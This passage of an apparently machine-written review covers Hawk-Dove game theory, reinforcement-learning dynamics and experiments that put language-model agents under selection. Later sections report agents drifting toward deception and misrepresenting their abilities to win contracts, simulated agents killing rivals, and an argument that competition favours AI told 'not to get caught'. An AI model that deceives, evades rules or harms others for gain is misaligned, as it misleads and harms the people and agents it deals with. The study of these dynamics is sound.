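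In the robot duels, the robots evolved to choose when to fight, even though a draw scored the same as a defeat. In Hawk-Dove terms, a robot that lost a fight did no worse than one that avoided it, so we would expect every robot to be willing to fight. In one species, the best robot at generation 100 followed its opponent even when it had less energy than the opponent. By generation 200, robots in this species rested when they were well behind on energy, while their opponents wasted energy moving around. By generation 315, they kept their distance and attacked only when they were sure to win.

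This resembles Maynard Smith and Parker's rule of attacking smaller rivals and retreating from larger ones, but a robot with less energy waits because it can still win later, whereas a small animal retreats to avoid injury. The designers also gave each robot a sensor that showed exactly how its energy compared with its opponent's, so the robots never had to judge an opponent's strength themselves.

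These contests could reveal little about spite. When two populations evolve against each other, a robot competes for a place in the next generation with members of its own population, not with the opponent it fights. So harming that opponent helps the robot only if it raises the robot's own score.

Sims's contest gave creatures the most choice between attacking the opponent and ignoring it, since a creature could win by reaching the cube first. Some creatures pushed their opponents away or held them down. But when Sims played the best creatures from different runs against each other, the overall winner used one arm to knock the cube aside and the other to catch it. Sims did not count how often creatures attacked, so we do not know whether attacks became more or less common as the creatures evolved.

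## Do agents that learn from reward become as aggressive as agents that are selected?

Agents that learn from reward can follow the same equation as a population under selection, but a pair of learners playing Hawk-Dove usually settles on different behaviour.

### A learning rule that works like selection

Börgers and Sarin (1997), in *Learning Through Reinforcement and Replicator Dynamics*, compared evolution with a simple rule called Cross learning. The learner chooses each action with some probability and receives payoffs between 0 and 1. If it takes an action that has probability π and earns a payoff of u, it raises that probability by αu(1 − π), where α is a small step size. It multiplies the probability of every other action by 1 − αu, so the probabilities still sum to 1.

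Suppose a learner plays hawk 30% of the time, hawk pays 0.8, dove pays 0.5 and α is 0.1:

1. When it plays hawk, its probability of hawk rises by 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.056.
2. When it plays dove, its probability of hawk falls by 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.015.
3. The average change is 0.3 × 0.056 − 0.7 × 0.015 = 0.0063.

For a population with 30% hawks and the same payoffs, the replicator equation gives 0.3 × 0.7 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.063, the same as the learner's result except for the factor α. A learner that often plays hawk has more chances to reinforce hawk, just as a common strategy has more individuals to pass it on.

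Börgers and Sarin proved that as the steps become smaller, the learner's probabilities follow the replicator equation. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, notes that this holds over any fixed period of time, which leaves open what happens in the very long run. With steps of a fixed size, luck can matter because every action that earns more than zero becomes more likely. A learner that happens to play hawk several times in a row may settle on it even if dove earns more. According to *The Evolutionary Dynamics of Independent Learning Agents in Population Games* (2020), a Cross learner whose probability reaches 0 or 1 never changes again. Ianni (2011) notes that such learners may therefore fail to learn an equilibrium even when every other action would earn them less.

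### Q-learning and exploration

A more widely used method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q of what each action is worth. In the simplest version, a learner that takes an action and receives reward r changes that action's estimate to

Q + α(r − Q)

It then chooses between hawk and dove with probabilities proportional to e^(Q/T). The temperature, T, controls exploration, which means trying actions that currently look worse. If Q is 1 unit higher for hawk than for dove, the learner still plays dove 12% of the time when T is 0.5, but less than 1% when T is 0.2.

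Kianercy and Galstyan (2011), in *Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player Two-Action Games*, analysed the equation for this process in the limit of small steps. If x is the probability of playing hawk, then in suitable units of time

dx/dt = x(1 − x)[(hawk payoff − dove payoff) − T ln(x/(1 − x))]

Without the last term, this is the replicator equation for two strategies. The last term pulls x towards one half, much as random mutation keeps both strategies in a population, so exploration can increase aggression when hawks would otherwise be rare. With V = 2 and C = 10, selection without mutation leads to 20% hawks, and adding the exploration term with T = 0.5 raises the share to about 29%.

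The equation assumes that the learner updates its estimates for both actions equally fast. Ordinary Q-learning updates only the estimate for the action just taken, so its estimate for a rarely used action is slow to rise when that action becomes more valuable. In 2010, Kaisers and Tuyls proposed dividing each update by the probability of the action. A learner that plays hawk 5% of the time then makes each hawk update 20 times larger, which compensates for updating hawk less often. This correction, called frequency adjustment, makes the algorithm fit the equation.

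*Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning* (2025) instead changes the equation to fit ordinary Q-learning, by scaling the speed of each action's updates by how often the learner takes that action. The new equation closely matched the average behavior of simulated learners with a step size of 0.01, while the older one described them inaccurately.

### Why two learners become a hawk and a dove

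In a single population, the share of hawks settles at V/C because more hawks mean more fights between hawks. A learner that always faces the same opponent doesn't have this problem, since it never meets itself. If two learners play hawk with probabilities x and y, and neither explores, the replicator equation becomes

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(V − yC)/2

dy/dt = y(1 − y)(V − xC)/2

When C is greater than V, both learners could in principle keep playing hawk with probability V/C. But if one becomes slightly more aggressive, the other gets a lower payoff from hawk and plays it less often. This raises the first learner's payoff from hawk, and the difference between them grows.

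The table shows the result for V = 2 and C = 4, when the learners start with hawk probabilities of 0.45 and 0.55:

| Time | First learner plays hawk | Second learner plays hawk | Meetings that become fights | Average payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45% | 55% | 25% | 0.4 and 0.6 |
| 2 | 37% | 63% | 23% | 0.3 and 0.8 |
| 4 | 20% | 80% | 16% | 0.1 and 1.3 |
| 6 | 5% | 95% | 5% | 0.0 and 1.8 |
| 8 | 1% | 99% | 1% | 0.0 and 2.0 |

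The learner that starts out more aggressive becomes a permanent hawk and gets the whole resource every time, while the other becomes a permanent dove. Fighting stops, and their average payoff rises to 1, compared with 0.5 in a single population with 50% hawks. As under the Bourgeois rule, a difference between the rivals settles every contest, but here the same individual always wins.

Selection can produce this outcome too. Realpe-Gomez, Szczesny and colleagues (2011), in *Fixation and escape times in stochastic game learning*, showed that the same equations describe two populations whose members fight only members of the other. One population becomes all hawks and the other all doves. The outcome therefore depends more on whether the two sides change separately than on whether they change by learning or by selection.

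There are two important exceptions. If V is greater than C, hawk always has the higher payoff, so both learners become hawks, as a selected population would. In a population of only two, selection makes both members hawks however severe injuries are, while two learners still split into a hawk and a dove if C is greater than V.

Garrido-Merchán writes that a training population of self-interested agents will settle at V/C. This is wrong for a fixed pair of learners, but close to right for a large group whose members meet at random. By the same equations, ten separate learners with V = 2 and C = 10 would end up as two hawks and eight doves, or 20% hawks, which equals V/C. Two learners would end up as one hawk and one dove, or 50% hawks, although they would never fight. The split also begins more slowly in a larger group, because each learner has less influence on what the others experience.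 With ten learners, small differences at first grow a ninth as fast as with two.

Simulated learners have divided into fixed roles in a related game, the minority game. An odd number of players repeatedly choose between two options, and those who choose the less popular one win. Zheng and colleagues describe a version with Q-learners in which most players stopped switching between options, while a single player kept switching, which benefited everyone else.

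### What if both learners start out the same?

If the two learners start with exactly the same probability of playing hawk, their probabilities stay equal under the equations and both move to V/C. But real learners estimate payoffs from a limited number of encounters, so chance soon gives them different experiences.

Realpe-Gomez and colleagues simulated this with V = 1 and C = 2. Both learners started by playing hawk 10% of the time and updated their behaviour after every batch of N rounds. Both moved close to 50%, then drifted apart until one was a hawk and the other a dove. Which learner took which role was random.

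Larger batches reduce the noise but only delay the split. The average time until each learner settled on one action grew with the logarithm of the batch size N, so each tenfold increase adds roughly the same delay. The same was true of two separate populations of N animals. But in a single population of N, the time until one strategy took over grew exponentially with N. A large single population can therefore keep its mixture of hawks and doves for a very long time, while a pair of learners soon loses its mixture even with large batches.

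Chance can also eliminate a strategy when two finite populations evolve without mutation, so both populations may end up all hawks. Realpe-Gomez and colleagues' learners, by contrast, generally became one hawk and one dove, partly because they scored both actions after each round, including the one they had not taken. Cross learners use only the payoff from the action they took, so they could more easily get stuck as two hawks.

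### How much exploration prevents the split?

Exploration makes both learners less predictable and so works against the split. For V = 2 and C = 4, the temperature needed to prevent it follows from three steps:

1. Suppose both learners play hawk about half the time, and let d be the small difference between their probabilities.
2. The feedback between them increases d at a rate of Cd/8, while exploration reduces it at a rate of Td.
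3. The difference therefore changes at a rate of (C/8 − T)d, and small differences die out if T is greater than C/8.

With C = 4, the threshold is 0.5. The table shows where the learners settle at different temperatures:

| Temperature | More aggressive learner plays hawk | Less aggressive learner plays hawk | Meetings that become fights | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1.00 |
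| 0.2 | 99% | 1% | 1% | 0.99 |
| 0.3 | 95% | 5% | 4% | 0.91 |
| 0.4 | 86% | 14% | 12% | 0.75 |
| Above 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 25% | 0.50 |

Exploration makes the outcome fairer but causes more fights. Above the threshold temperature, the learners behave like a single selected population and lose as much to fighting. The threshold rises with C because more severe injuries strengthen the feedback between the learners. If V is not half of C, the probability at which the learners are equal is no longer one half, and a somewhat lower temperature can keep them there.

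Forgetting has the same effect as exploration. In Realpe-Gomez and colleagues' model, learners could give less weight to older rounds. With C = 2, they stayed near 50% if the rate of forgetting was more than a quarter (again C/8) of their sensitivity to payoffs.

Kianercy and Galstyan also found that two learners with two actions each settle down at any positive temperature instead of cycling. Yang, Piliouras and Basanta (2017) proved this formally in *Bifurcation Mechanism Design* and showed that a temporary rise in temperature can have a permanent effect. In a game where two players do best by making matching choices, one learner chose its first action about 5% of the time. After Yang and colleagues raised and then lowered its temperature, the learner chose that action 99.7% of the time. In Hawk-Dove, we expect a temporary rise above the threshold to erase the roles, after which chance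 could make the former dove the new hawk.

### One network playing itself

Developers often train a game-playing network against copies of itself. If one network plays both sides and can't tell them apart, it plays hawk with the same probability on each side, so the two sides can't become one hawk and one dove. When the network learns to play hawk more often, its opponent does too, which lowers the reward for playing hawk. The probability of hawk then settles at V/C, as it does in a single population.

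This result depends on two details of the training. First, the network's input must not show which side it is playing. If the input shows which player arrived first, for example, the network could learn to play hawk when first and dove when second, as Bourgeois animals do. Second, each copy's reward must depend only on its own payoff. If the developers instead reward the network for the combined payoff of both copies, it should learn to play dove, because a fight lowers that combined payoff by C.

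### Policy gradients react more slowly

Many modern systems learn by a policy-gradient method, which uses gradient training to adjust the probabilities of actions instead of estimating each action's value as Q-learning does. The network computes a score for each action, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, compared this with the replicator equation. Let π be an action's current probability, u its payoff and ū the learner's average payoff. With a step size of η, the action's score changes by

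- η(u − ū) under replicator dynamics
- ηπ(u − ū) under the softmax policy gradient.

Because of the extra factor π, a policy-gradient learner hardly changes the score of an action it rarely takes, even if that action has become much better. With two actions, its probabilities change at 2x(1 − x) times the replicator speed, where x is the probability of one of the actions. That is half the replicator speed when x is 50%, but only about a fiftieth when x is 1%.

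In Hawk-Dove, policy gradients have the same resting points as the replicator equation, so they don't make a learner permanently more aggressive, but they can keep it aggressive long after fighting has stopped being worthwhile. Suppose training has made a learner play hawk 99% of the time, and injury then becomes harmful enough that dove's payoff is 1 higher than hawk's. The learner takes 4.6 units of time to fall to 50% hawk under the replicator equation, compared with 54 under the policy gradient with the same step size.

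Hennes and colleagues demonstrated the problem in a game where a player could either forfeit a round or try to win it by showing the same side of a coin as its opponent. The opponent showed heads for the first 40% of rounds and tails for the rest. The policy-gradient learner adapted so slowly that the longer the game lasted, the further it fell behind a player that always chose tails. A learner following a discrete version of the replicator equation fell behind by only a fixed amount, however long the game lasted.

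The difference can also change the long-run result when a game has more than two actions. In a version of rock-paper-scissors with unequal payoffs, replicator learners approached the Nash equilibrium when their behaviour was averaged over time, but policy-gradient learners did not.

Hennes and colleagues' solution, neural replicator dynamics, removes the factor π by changing one line of the policy-gradient algorithm. They tested it with neural networks in two simplified forms of poker and a card-bidding game, and repeatedly reversed the rewards during training. In all three games, the new method got closer to equilibrium, and faster, than the ordinary policy gradient.

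This faster adaptation has a drawback when the learner sees only the results of the actions it takes. *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Morrill, Bowling and colleagues, 2022) explains that the new method must then divide by the probability of the sampled action, much as frequency adjustment does in Q-learning. An action with a probability of 1% gets an update 100 times larger when it occurs, which makes training noisier. In the ordinary policy gradient, the factor π cancels this division. The paper proposes a compromise that limits the size of these corrections.

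### Do learners split in waiting contests?

Learners might also take fixed roles in a war of attrition, but there is little direct evidence of this. Zheng and colleagues' 2026 review of reinforcement learning in evolutionary games covers neither wars of attrition nor all-pay contests, in which every competitor pays its bid but only the highest bidder wins.

In a simplified case, the prize is worth 10, and each of two learners can either leave at once or stay for up to 12 units of time. If both stay, each loses 12 and has an even chance of winning, so their average payoff is 5 − 12 = −7. If both leave at once, each has an even chance of the prize and averages 5. These are the payoffs of a Hawk-Dove game with V = 10 and C = 24. Without exploration, one learner should therefore come to stay every time and the other to leave at once, so neither wastes time waiting. Learners that can choose from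 a full range of waiting times might behave differently.

### Learners that remember past play

The learners described so far choose between hawk and dove without considering the previous round. A learner that remembers earlier rounds can also learn to retaliate, which greatly increases the number of possible outcomes.

Askenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues (2024) showed in *The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion* that Q-learners and replicator-type learners that remember a limited number of rounds can settle on almost any achievable pair of average payoffs, provided that each learner gets more than the lowest payoff its opponent could hold it to. In Hawk-Dove with V = 2 and C = 4, that lowest payoff is 0, because a learner can always play dove against a hawk and get 0.

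Two learners with memory could therefore both play dove and earn 1 each, kept peaceful by the threat of retaliation. They could also take turns playing hawk, or keep fighting in almost half of all rounds and earn barely more than 0. The result shows that learners can sustain any of these outcomes if they are patient, remember enough rounds and start close to it, but it doesn't show which outcome is likely.

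In simulations described by Zheng and colleagues, two Q-learners playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma reached high levels of cooperation when they updated their estimates slowly and gave future rewards a lot of weight. Defectors would have taken over under the ordinary replicator equation, which models selection.

Similar learners also developed fair behaviour in the ultimatum game, where they remembered the previous round's offer and the responder's demand. Responders learned to hold out for better offers, which lost them some deals at first but forced proposers to offer more. Their rejections were selfish rather than spiteful, because holding out earned them more in the long run.

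## Which strategies spread when language-model agents are put under selection?

Selection can act on language-model agents without changing the models. Researchers vary the instructions an agent receives, or the strategy a model has written for it, and let the higher-scoring versions spread. In most language-model versions of Sugarscape, however, the agents had no differences that selection could act on.

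Many of these experiments use the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players earn 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it earns 5 and the other earns nothing. Defecting always raises a player's own score in that round, by 1 or 2 points, and lowers the other's by 3 or 4, so the harm is selfish. No single move lets a player hurt a rival by lowering its own score. Over many rounds, however, an aggressive strategy can provoke so much retaliation that both players end up worse off.

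### Aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies

In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025), Willis, Du and colleagues tested ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which much stronger models have since replaced. They asked each model to describe 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies, then had ChatGPT-4o turn the descriptions into code. Twelve agents, each assigned one of the three attitudes, went through a Moran process until all of them had the same attitude. Before each replacement, every agent played 1,000 rounds against every other, using a strategy drawn at random for each match from those written for its attitude. An agent's total payoff was its fitness.

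Some runs began with four agents of each attitude, and others with eight aggressive agents and two of each other attitude. If attitude made no difference to payoffs, each attitude would win in proportion to its starting share. Some runs also had noise, which gave every move a 10% chance of flipping to its opposite.

These are the average payoffs per round for the strategies that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote when asked directly:

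| | Against aggressive | Against cooperative | Against neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Aggressive, no noise** | 1.56 | 1.42 | 1.44 |
| **Cooperative, no noise** | 1.41 | 2.99 | 2.98 |
| **Aggressive, with noise** | 1.51 | 1.45 | 1.58 |
| **Cooperative, with noise** | 1.53 | 2.07 | 2.06 |

In an evenly divided population, an aggressive agent meets three aggressive, four cooperative and four neutral agents. Without noise, it averages (3 × 1.56 + 4 × 1.42 + 4 × 1.44)/11 = 1.47. The same calculation for the other cases gives:

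| Starting population | Aggressive agents earn | Cooperative agents earn | Runs that aggressive agents won |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Even, no noise** | 1.47 | 2.41 | 4% |
| **Even, with noise** | 1.51 | 1.87 | 15% |
| **Aggressive majority, no noise** | 1.51 | 1.84 | 36% |
| **Aggressive majority, with noise** | 1.51 | 1.68 | 41% |

Aggressive agents earn about 1.5 in every case. Cooperative agents do well when they meet each other or neutral agents, which behave almost the same way. They have fewer such partners when most agents are aggressive, and noise reduces what they earn with those partners because an accidental defection can start a long exchange of retaliation. Cooperative agents still earn more than aggressive ones in all four cases. Aggressive agents won 41% of runs in the last case because they started as 67% of the population, but that is fewer than the 67% of runs they would be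 expected to win by chance.

Willis and colleagues suggest that noise helps aggressive agents because an opponent cannot tell a deliberate defection from an accidental one. In this example, that advantage was small. Noise raised an aggressive agent's payoff against cooperative ones only from 1.42 to 1.45, while it lowered the payoffs of two cooperative agents by 0.92 each.

ChatGPT-4o wrote more effective aggressive strategies. With an aggressive majority and no noise, its aggressive and cooperative agents each initially earned about 1.94. Aggressive agents won 66% of those runs, almost exactly their initial share of the population.

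Some of these strategies were spiteful in effect. When ChatGPT-4o criticised and rewrote its strategies before using them, two cooperative agents earned 2.99 each, while an aggressive agent earned 2.57 against a cooperative one, which earned 2.53. Aggression lowered the aggressor's payoff by 0.42 and its opponent's by 0.46. In a population of 12, that harm lowers the average payoff of the other 11 agents by only 0.46/11, or about 0.04. This relative gain for the aggressor would outweigh its own loss only in a population of two.

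### Do newer models write more successful aggression?

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the experiment in May 2026 with four newer models and 500 runs for each setting instead of 100. A second study, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Not a Monolith*, followed in August with four Chinese models. Stronger models have come out since both. Each model wrote strategies in three ways: from a direct request, after criticising its first attempt, and for a real-world situation such as trade talks. The table shows the percentage of runs that aggressive agents won, with the range across the three kinds of request:

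| | Even, no noise | Even, with noise | Aggressive majority, no noise | Aggressive majority, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Starting share** | 33 | 33 | 67 | 67 |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6** | 2–23 | 24–29 | 12–59 | 60–64 |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 2–24 | 20–40 | 24–65 | 61–77 |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 14–27 | 31–36 | 36–62 | 63–70 |
| **GPT-5.4 Mini** | 2–12 | 14–31 | 22–46 | 52–66 |
| **DeepSeek V4 Pro** | 9–16 | 38–42 | 37–48 | 72–75 |
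| **Qwen3-Max** | 1–14 | 29–44 | 19–43 | 58–77 |
| **Kimi K2.5** | 2–18 | 25–31 | 17–57 | 55–63 |
| **GLM-5.1** | 8–23 | 35–41 | 45–70 | 66–80 |

In evenly split populations without noise, aggressive agents never won most often. In the May study, cooperative agents led in ten of the twelve combinations of model and request, and neutral agents led in the other two. In the August study, cooperative agents led in only six of twelve. Many of the contests between cooperative and neutral agents were nearly tied, so that number rose to nine when a different model turned a tenth of the strategies into code.

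The highest final share of aggressive agents in the May study was 77%, for Gemini 2.5 Flash with noise and an aggressive majority. That is only ten percentage points above the starting share, and just three of the twelve combinations exceeded 67%. The payoffs without noise help explain Gemini's result. Against aggressive agents, its aggressive strategies earned 1.29 and its cooperative ones 0.99. In a population with eight aggressive agents, aggressive agents therefore averaged 1.43 and cooperative ones 1.33, even before any damage from noise.

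Uncompromising aggression failed when opponents retaliated. When prompted directly, Qwen3-Max wrote aggressive strategies that never cooperated. Cooperative opponents soon stopped cooperating too, so both sides earned about 1 point per round. Aggressive agents won 1% of runs in evenly split populations.

Aggressive agents did better when their strategies were milder. They won 23% of runs when Claude Sonnet 4.6 criticised and rewrote its strategies, compared with 2% when it did not. The difference in cooperation rates between cooperative and aggressive strategies also fell, from 56 percentage points to 16. An agent labelled "aggressive" may therefore win with a strategy that cooperates most of the time.

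The 500 runs in each setting all drew on the same 75 strategies, so repeating the runs reduces the effect of chance in the Moran process but not the effect of chance in which strategies the model wrote.

### When retaliation has no time to work

Cooperative strategies depend on a long future, in which a defector loses more to retaliation than it first gained. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, varied that future by ending each match with a fixed probability after every round. Here is what a player can expect in total from a match against tit-for-tat, ignoring the 30-round limit on matches:

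| Chance of ending after each round | Always cooperate | Always defect |
|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 30 | 14 |
| **25%** | 12 | 8 |
| **75%** | 4 | 5.3 |

Always defecting becomes better than always cooperating when the chance of ending exceeds 50%.

The 24 agents in the main tournaments were two copies each of ten classic strategies and two language models. The models chose every move themselves and were given the probability that a match would end. After each of five phases, the number of copies of each strategy changed in proportion to the square of its relative score.

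At 75%, Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated in only 2% of moves and grew from 2 agents to 16. The other eight survivors played a version of tit-for-tat that begins by defecting. GPT-4o mini cooperated in 96% of moves and died out, although its average over the tournament, 2.17 points per move, was almost the same as Gemini's 2.21. Gemini's average was probably so low because, once it had spread, its agents mostly met other defectors and earned 1 point per move.

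Both models kept or slightly increased their numbers when the chance of ending was 10% or 25%. At 25%, no strategy gained or lost an agent. This is weaker evidence of stability than it seems. The program rounded to whole agents, so a strategy with two copies had to score about 12% above average to earn a third, and Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once.

Gemini's defection was selfish, because defecting earned a higher payoff than cooperating, whatever the opponent did, when the game would probably end at once. In the experiment, selection favoured a model that adjusts to short games over one that does not. There is no evidence in it that the models would accept a lower payoff to hurt others.

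### Programs that read each other's code

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025), agents based on the model Kimi K2 wrote programs that could read their opponent's code before choosing a move. One type of agent was told to maximise its score cooperatively, another to deceive its opponent where that helped, and a third simply to maximise its score. The researchers measured how well each type did against the others, then used the replicator equation to calculate which would spread.

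In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a population of only cooperative agents was stable, and so was one of only deceptive agents, so the outcome depended on the starting mix. In a second game, score-maximising agents took over whatever the starting mix.

That second game, the Coin Game, does contain a directly harmful action. Two players, one red and one blue, move around a grid where red and blue coins appear. A player gains 1 point for taking any coin, but taking one of the rival's colour also deducts 2 points from the rival. If each player takes ten coins, five of them in the rival's colour, both finish with 10 − 5 × 2 = 0 points.

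Taking the rival's coin is aggressive but also profitable, so the spread of score-maximisers is evidence for selfish aggression, not for spite. A spiteful player would pass up a coin of its own to take one that hurt its rival more. The study did not test for spite. It also included only three types of agent, and selection could not produce new ones.

### Why large groups did worse than small ones

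Retaliation in a two-player match hurts the player who defected, but in a large group, a player who retaliates by no longer cooperating hurts everyone. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, studied selection in groups using Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, small models that stronger ones have since overtaken.

Each model wrote 512 "collective" and 512 "selfish" strategies for each of three games:

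- In the public goods game, each contribution of 1 doubles and the group shares it equally.
- In the collective-risk game, everyone receives 2 if at least half the group contributes, and each player who does not contribute keeps 1.
- In the common-resource game, players harvest a shared stock that recovers only if enough of them show restraint.

The simulation had 512 users, each with an assistant that ran one of these strategies. In every generation, the assistants played in random groups of 4 or 64. Each user then looked at one other user and copied that user's choice of model and attitude with a probability given by the Fermi rule. After 2,000 generations, the results were:

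| | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Public goods** | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| **Collective risk** | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| **Common resource** | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

Welfare is the group's total payoff on a scale from the lowest possible to the highest. In the collective-risk game, the lowest payoff occurs when a group falls one contributor short of the threshold, so a group of 64 in which nobody contributes scores 24%, slightly above the reported 23%.

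One reason for the difference is the payoffs. In the public goods game, a contributor in a group of 4 gets back 2/4 of its contribution, so it loses 0.5 of each unit it contributes. In a group of 64, it gets back only 2/64 and loses 0.97. The incentive to free-ride is therefore almost twice as strong in the larger group.

Another reason, Willis and colleagues suggest, is that small groups are more likely to consist entirely of collective users, and these groups can earn so much that their members' strategies spread. If half the users are collective, 1 in 16 groups of four is all collective, while for groups of 64 the chance is practically zero.

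Lucky groupings are probably not the main cause, however. Playing 16 games per generation instead of 4 should have evened out more of each assistant's luck, but it hardly changed the results. Each player's influence on its group may matter more. One defector in a group of four lowers the share of cooperators by 25 percentage points, enough to make some of the written strategies stop cooperating. In a group of 64, one defector lowers the share by less than 2 points, and most strategies would not react. A selfish strategy therefore risks losing its partners' cooperation only in the small group.

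The choice of model also affected welfare. In the common-resource game with groups of four, 84% of users ended up with Gemini, whose selfish strategies kept the resource in good condition when groups were small. About half of those users had selfish strategies, so selfish instructions did not always ruin the resource.

Players in these games cannot attack each other. A player who withholds a contribution in a group of 64 gains 0.97 and reduces everyone else's payoff by 0.03 each. Selection favoured withholding because it raised the player's own payoff, and would have favoured it even if no player had cared about doing better than the others.

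### Winning by losing less

Relative success can still matter in such games if the population is small enough. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of the collective-risk game with six players, who each start with 40 units. Over ten rounds they pay into a pool with a target of 120 units, an equal share of which is 20. If the pool ends below the target, everyone loses all their remaining money with probability p.

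Everyone at a table faces the same risk, so whoever contributes less always expects more than the others. Suppose p is 0.9 and five players contribute 20 each:

| Sixth player contributes | Pool | Sixth player expects | Each of the others expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| **20** | 120 | 20 | 20 |
| **18** | 118 | 2.2 | 2.0 |

If the sixth player holds back 2 units, it loses 17.8 and each of the others loses 18. It finishes ahead of them, as a hawk does in a population of two. The result is the same as that of spite, in game theorists' loose sense of the word, although a player might fall short by mistake or in the hope that someone else will make up the difference.

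Huynh and colleagues measured how five models played in mixed groups: Grok 4.20, Qwen3-235B, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. They then calculated which model would spread if agents copied those with higher payoffs. When the whole population was a single group of six, selection favoured the model that contributed least, and groups met the target less often. In a population of 30 that formed random groups, selection favoured a model that contributed exactly its fair share when the risk was moderate or high, because a player that makes its own group fail falls far behind players in groups that succeed.

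The models in this experiment mostly had fixed habits. Four of the five contributed even when p was zero and contributing could only lose them money. Selection therefore favored some existing habits over others, and none of the models learned to withhold contributions to gain an advantage.

### When agents could kill

Agents could kill each other in *Why Are We Moral?*, the simulation in which a selfish agent attacked a rival without provocation. Besides selfish agents, it had agents instructed to favour their kin, to cooperate with those who reciprocated, or to help everyone. When food was plentiful, kin-focused agents survived in six of eight runs, more often than any other type. They accepted help from the agents who helped everyone and used the surplus to support their own families.

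When food was scarce, selfish agents attacked each other, and kin-focused agents struck selfish ones first. Both types rarely survived. Agents that returned favours survived in three of four runs. Killing was rare throughout, but four runs are too few to show that selection works against it. The attacks may not have been spiteful, since killing a competitor for scarce food may benefit the killer.

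### A trait that nobody rewarded

Selection can change a behaviour that doesn't affect payoffs if it tends to occur together with one that does. Biologists call these correlated traits. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) demonstrated the effect with 20 agents that all used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions that a model receives before each task.

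The experiment worked as follows:

1. Each agent starts with 1,000 units of currency. In each of 25 rounds, it answers an arithmetic problem with five-digit numbers and receives 100 for any answer, right or wrong.
2. In one market, a wrong answer costs 500. In the other, wrong answers cost nothing, but the agent pays 1 for every token it writes. A token is a word or part of a word.
3. Agents that run out of money disappear. For each one, a language model rewrites the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors, and a new agent starts with the result.

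In a third version, nobody paid or earned anything and two random agents disappeared each round. This showed what the rewriting did without selection. The table gives averages over ten runs of each version:

| | Correct answers, first round | Correct answers, last round | Tokens, first round | Tokens, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Wrong answers cost money** | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| **Tokens cost money** | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
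| **No selection** | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

An agent that wrote 309 tokens per problem lost 209 units a round and went bankrupt in the fifth. Prompts that discouraged writing survived longer. Some evolved prompts included instructions to be "a silent calculator" or not to write a single word. But Claude works out difficult sums by writing down the steps, so agents that wrote less made more mistakes. Across all agents, accuracy and token count had a correlation of 0.82.

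The third version strengthens the evidence that selection for low cost reduced accuracy. Without selection, rewriting the prompts seemed if anything to make agents more accurate, although that rise was not statistically significant. The rewriting therefore does not explain the fall. In the other market, however, it may have contributed to the improvement.

The agents did not know the payment rules, received no feedback and remembered nothing from earlier rounds, so they could not have planned to cut corners. They could affect each other only by doing well enough to have their prompts copied, so the experiment contains no aggression. But it shows how a harmful tendency could spread without being rewarded, if the prompts that earned the most money also happened to encourage it.

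In *Evolving Deception* (2026), agents competed for contracts and rewrote their own instructions after reflecting on the results. Across 50 scenarios and six language-model agents, they drifted towards deception even where honest strategies could still succeed. They misrepresented their abilities in order to win contracts, which is selfish and may harm losing rivals. But each agent changed its behaviour in response to its own experience, which is closer to learning from reward than to selection.

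## Would selection among AI agents favour spite, and what would prevent it?

Companies keep the AI models and prompts that do well, drop the rest and copy their competitors' successes, although nobody runs a Moran process on AI agents outside experiments. Researchers disagree about whether this keeping and copying is the kind of selection that makes animals selfish.

### Natural selection or domestication?

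*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that competition between companies and between armed forces will select for selfish AI, meaning AI that pursues its own interests with little regard for humans. Suppose one firm tells its agents never to break the law, and another tells them not to get caught. The second firm's agents have more options, so they tend to earn more, and other firms copy them. One developer cannot stop this by building a well-behaved system. This selfishness differs from spite because a selfish AI would harm people when it gained by doing so.

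Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, replied that this argument misunderstands natural selection. Boudry's summary of their case, *The Selfish Machine* (2025), accepts that AI systems vary, that new versions inherit traits from old ones, and that some versions spread more than others. Dogs met the same conditions, yet most became gentle because breeders rejected those that bit people. AI companies likewise retrain models that behave badly. Competition between companies need not change this, since airlines compete fiercely and flying has become safer. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) agrees and predicts that selection for usefulness will make AI submissive and sycophantic.

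Boudry mentions pit bulls as an exception, since people bred them to attack other animals, though not their owners. This matters for spite because users have good reason to reject an AI that harms them, but a firm choosing a trading agent may welcome one that ruins competitors' agents. Or the firm may look only at which agent made the most money and never learn how it did so. Human control over which agents are copied therefore gives rival agents little protection.

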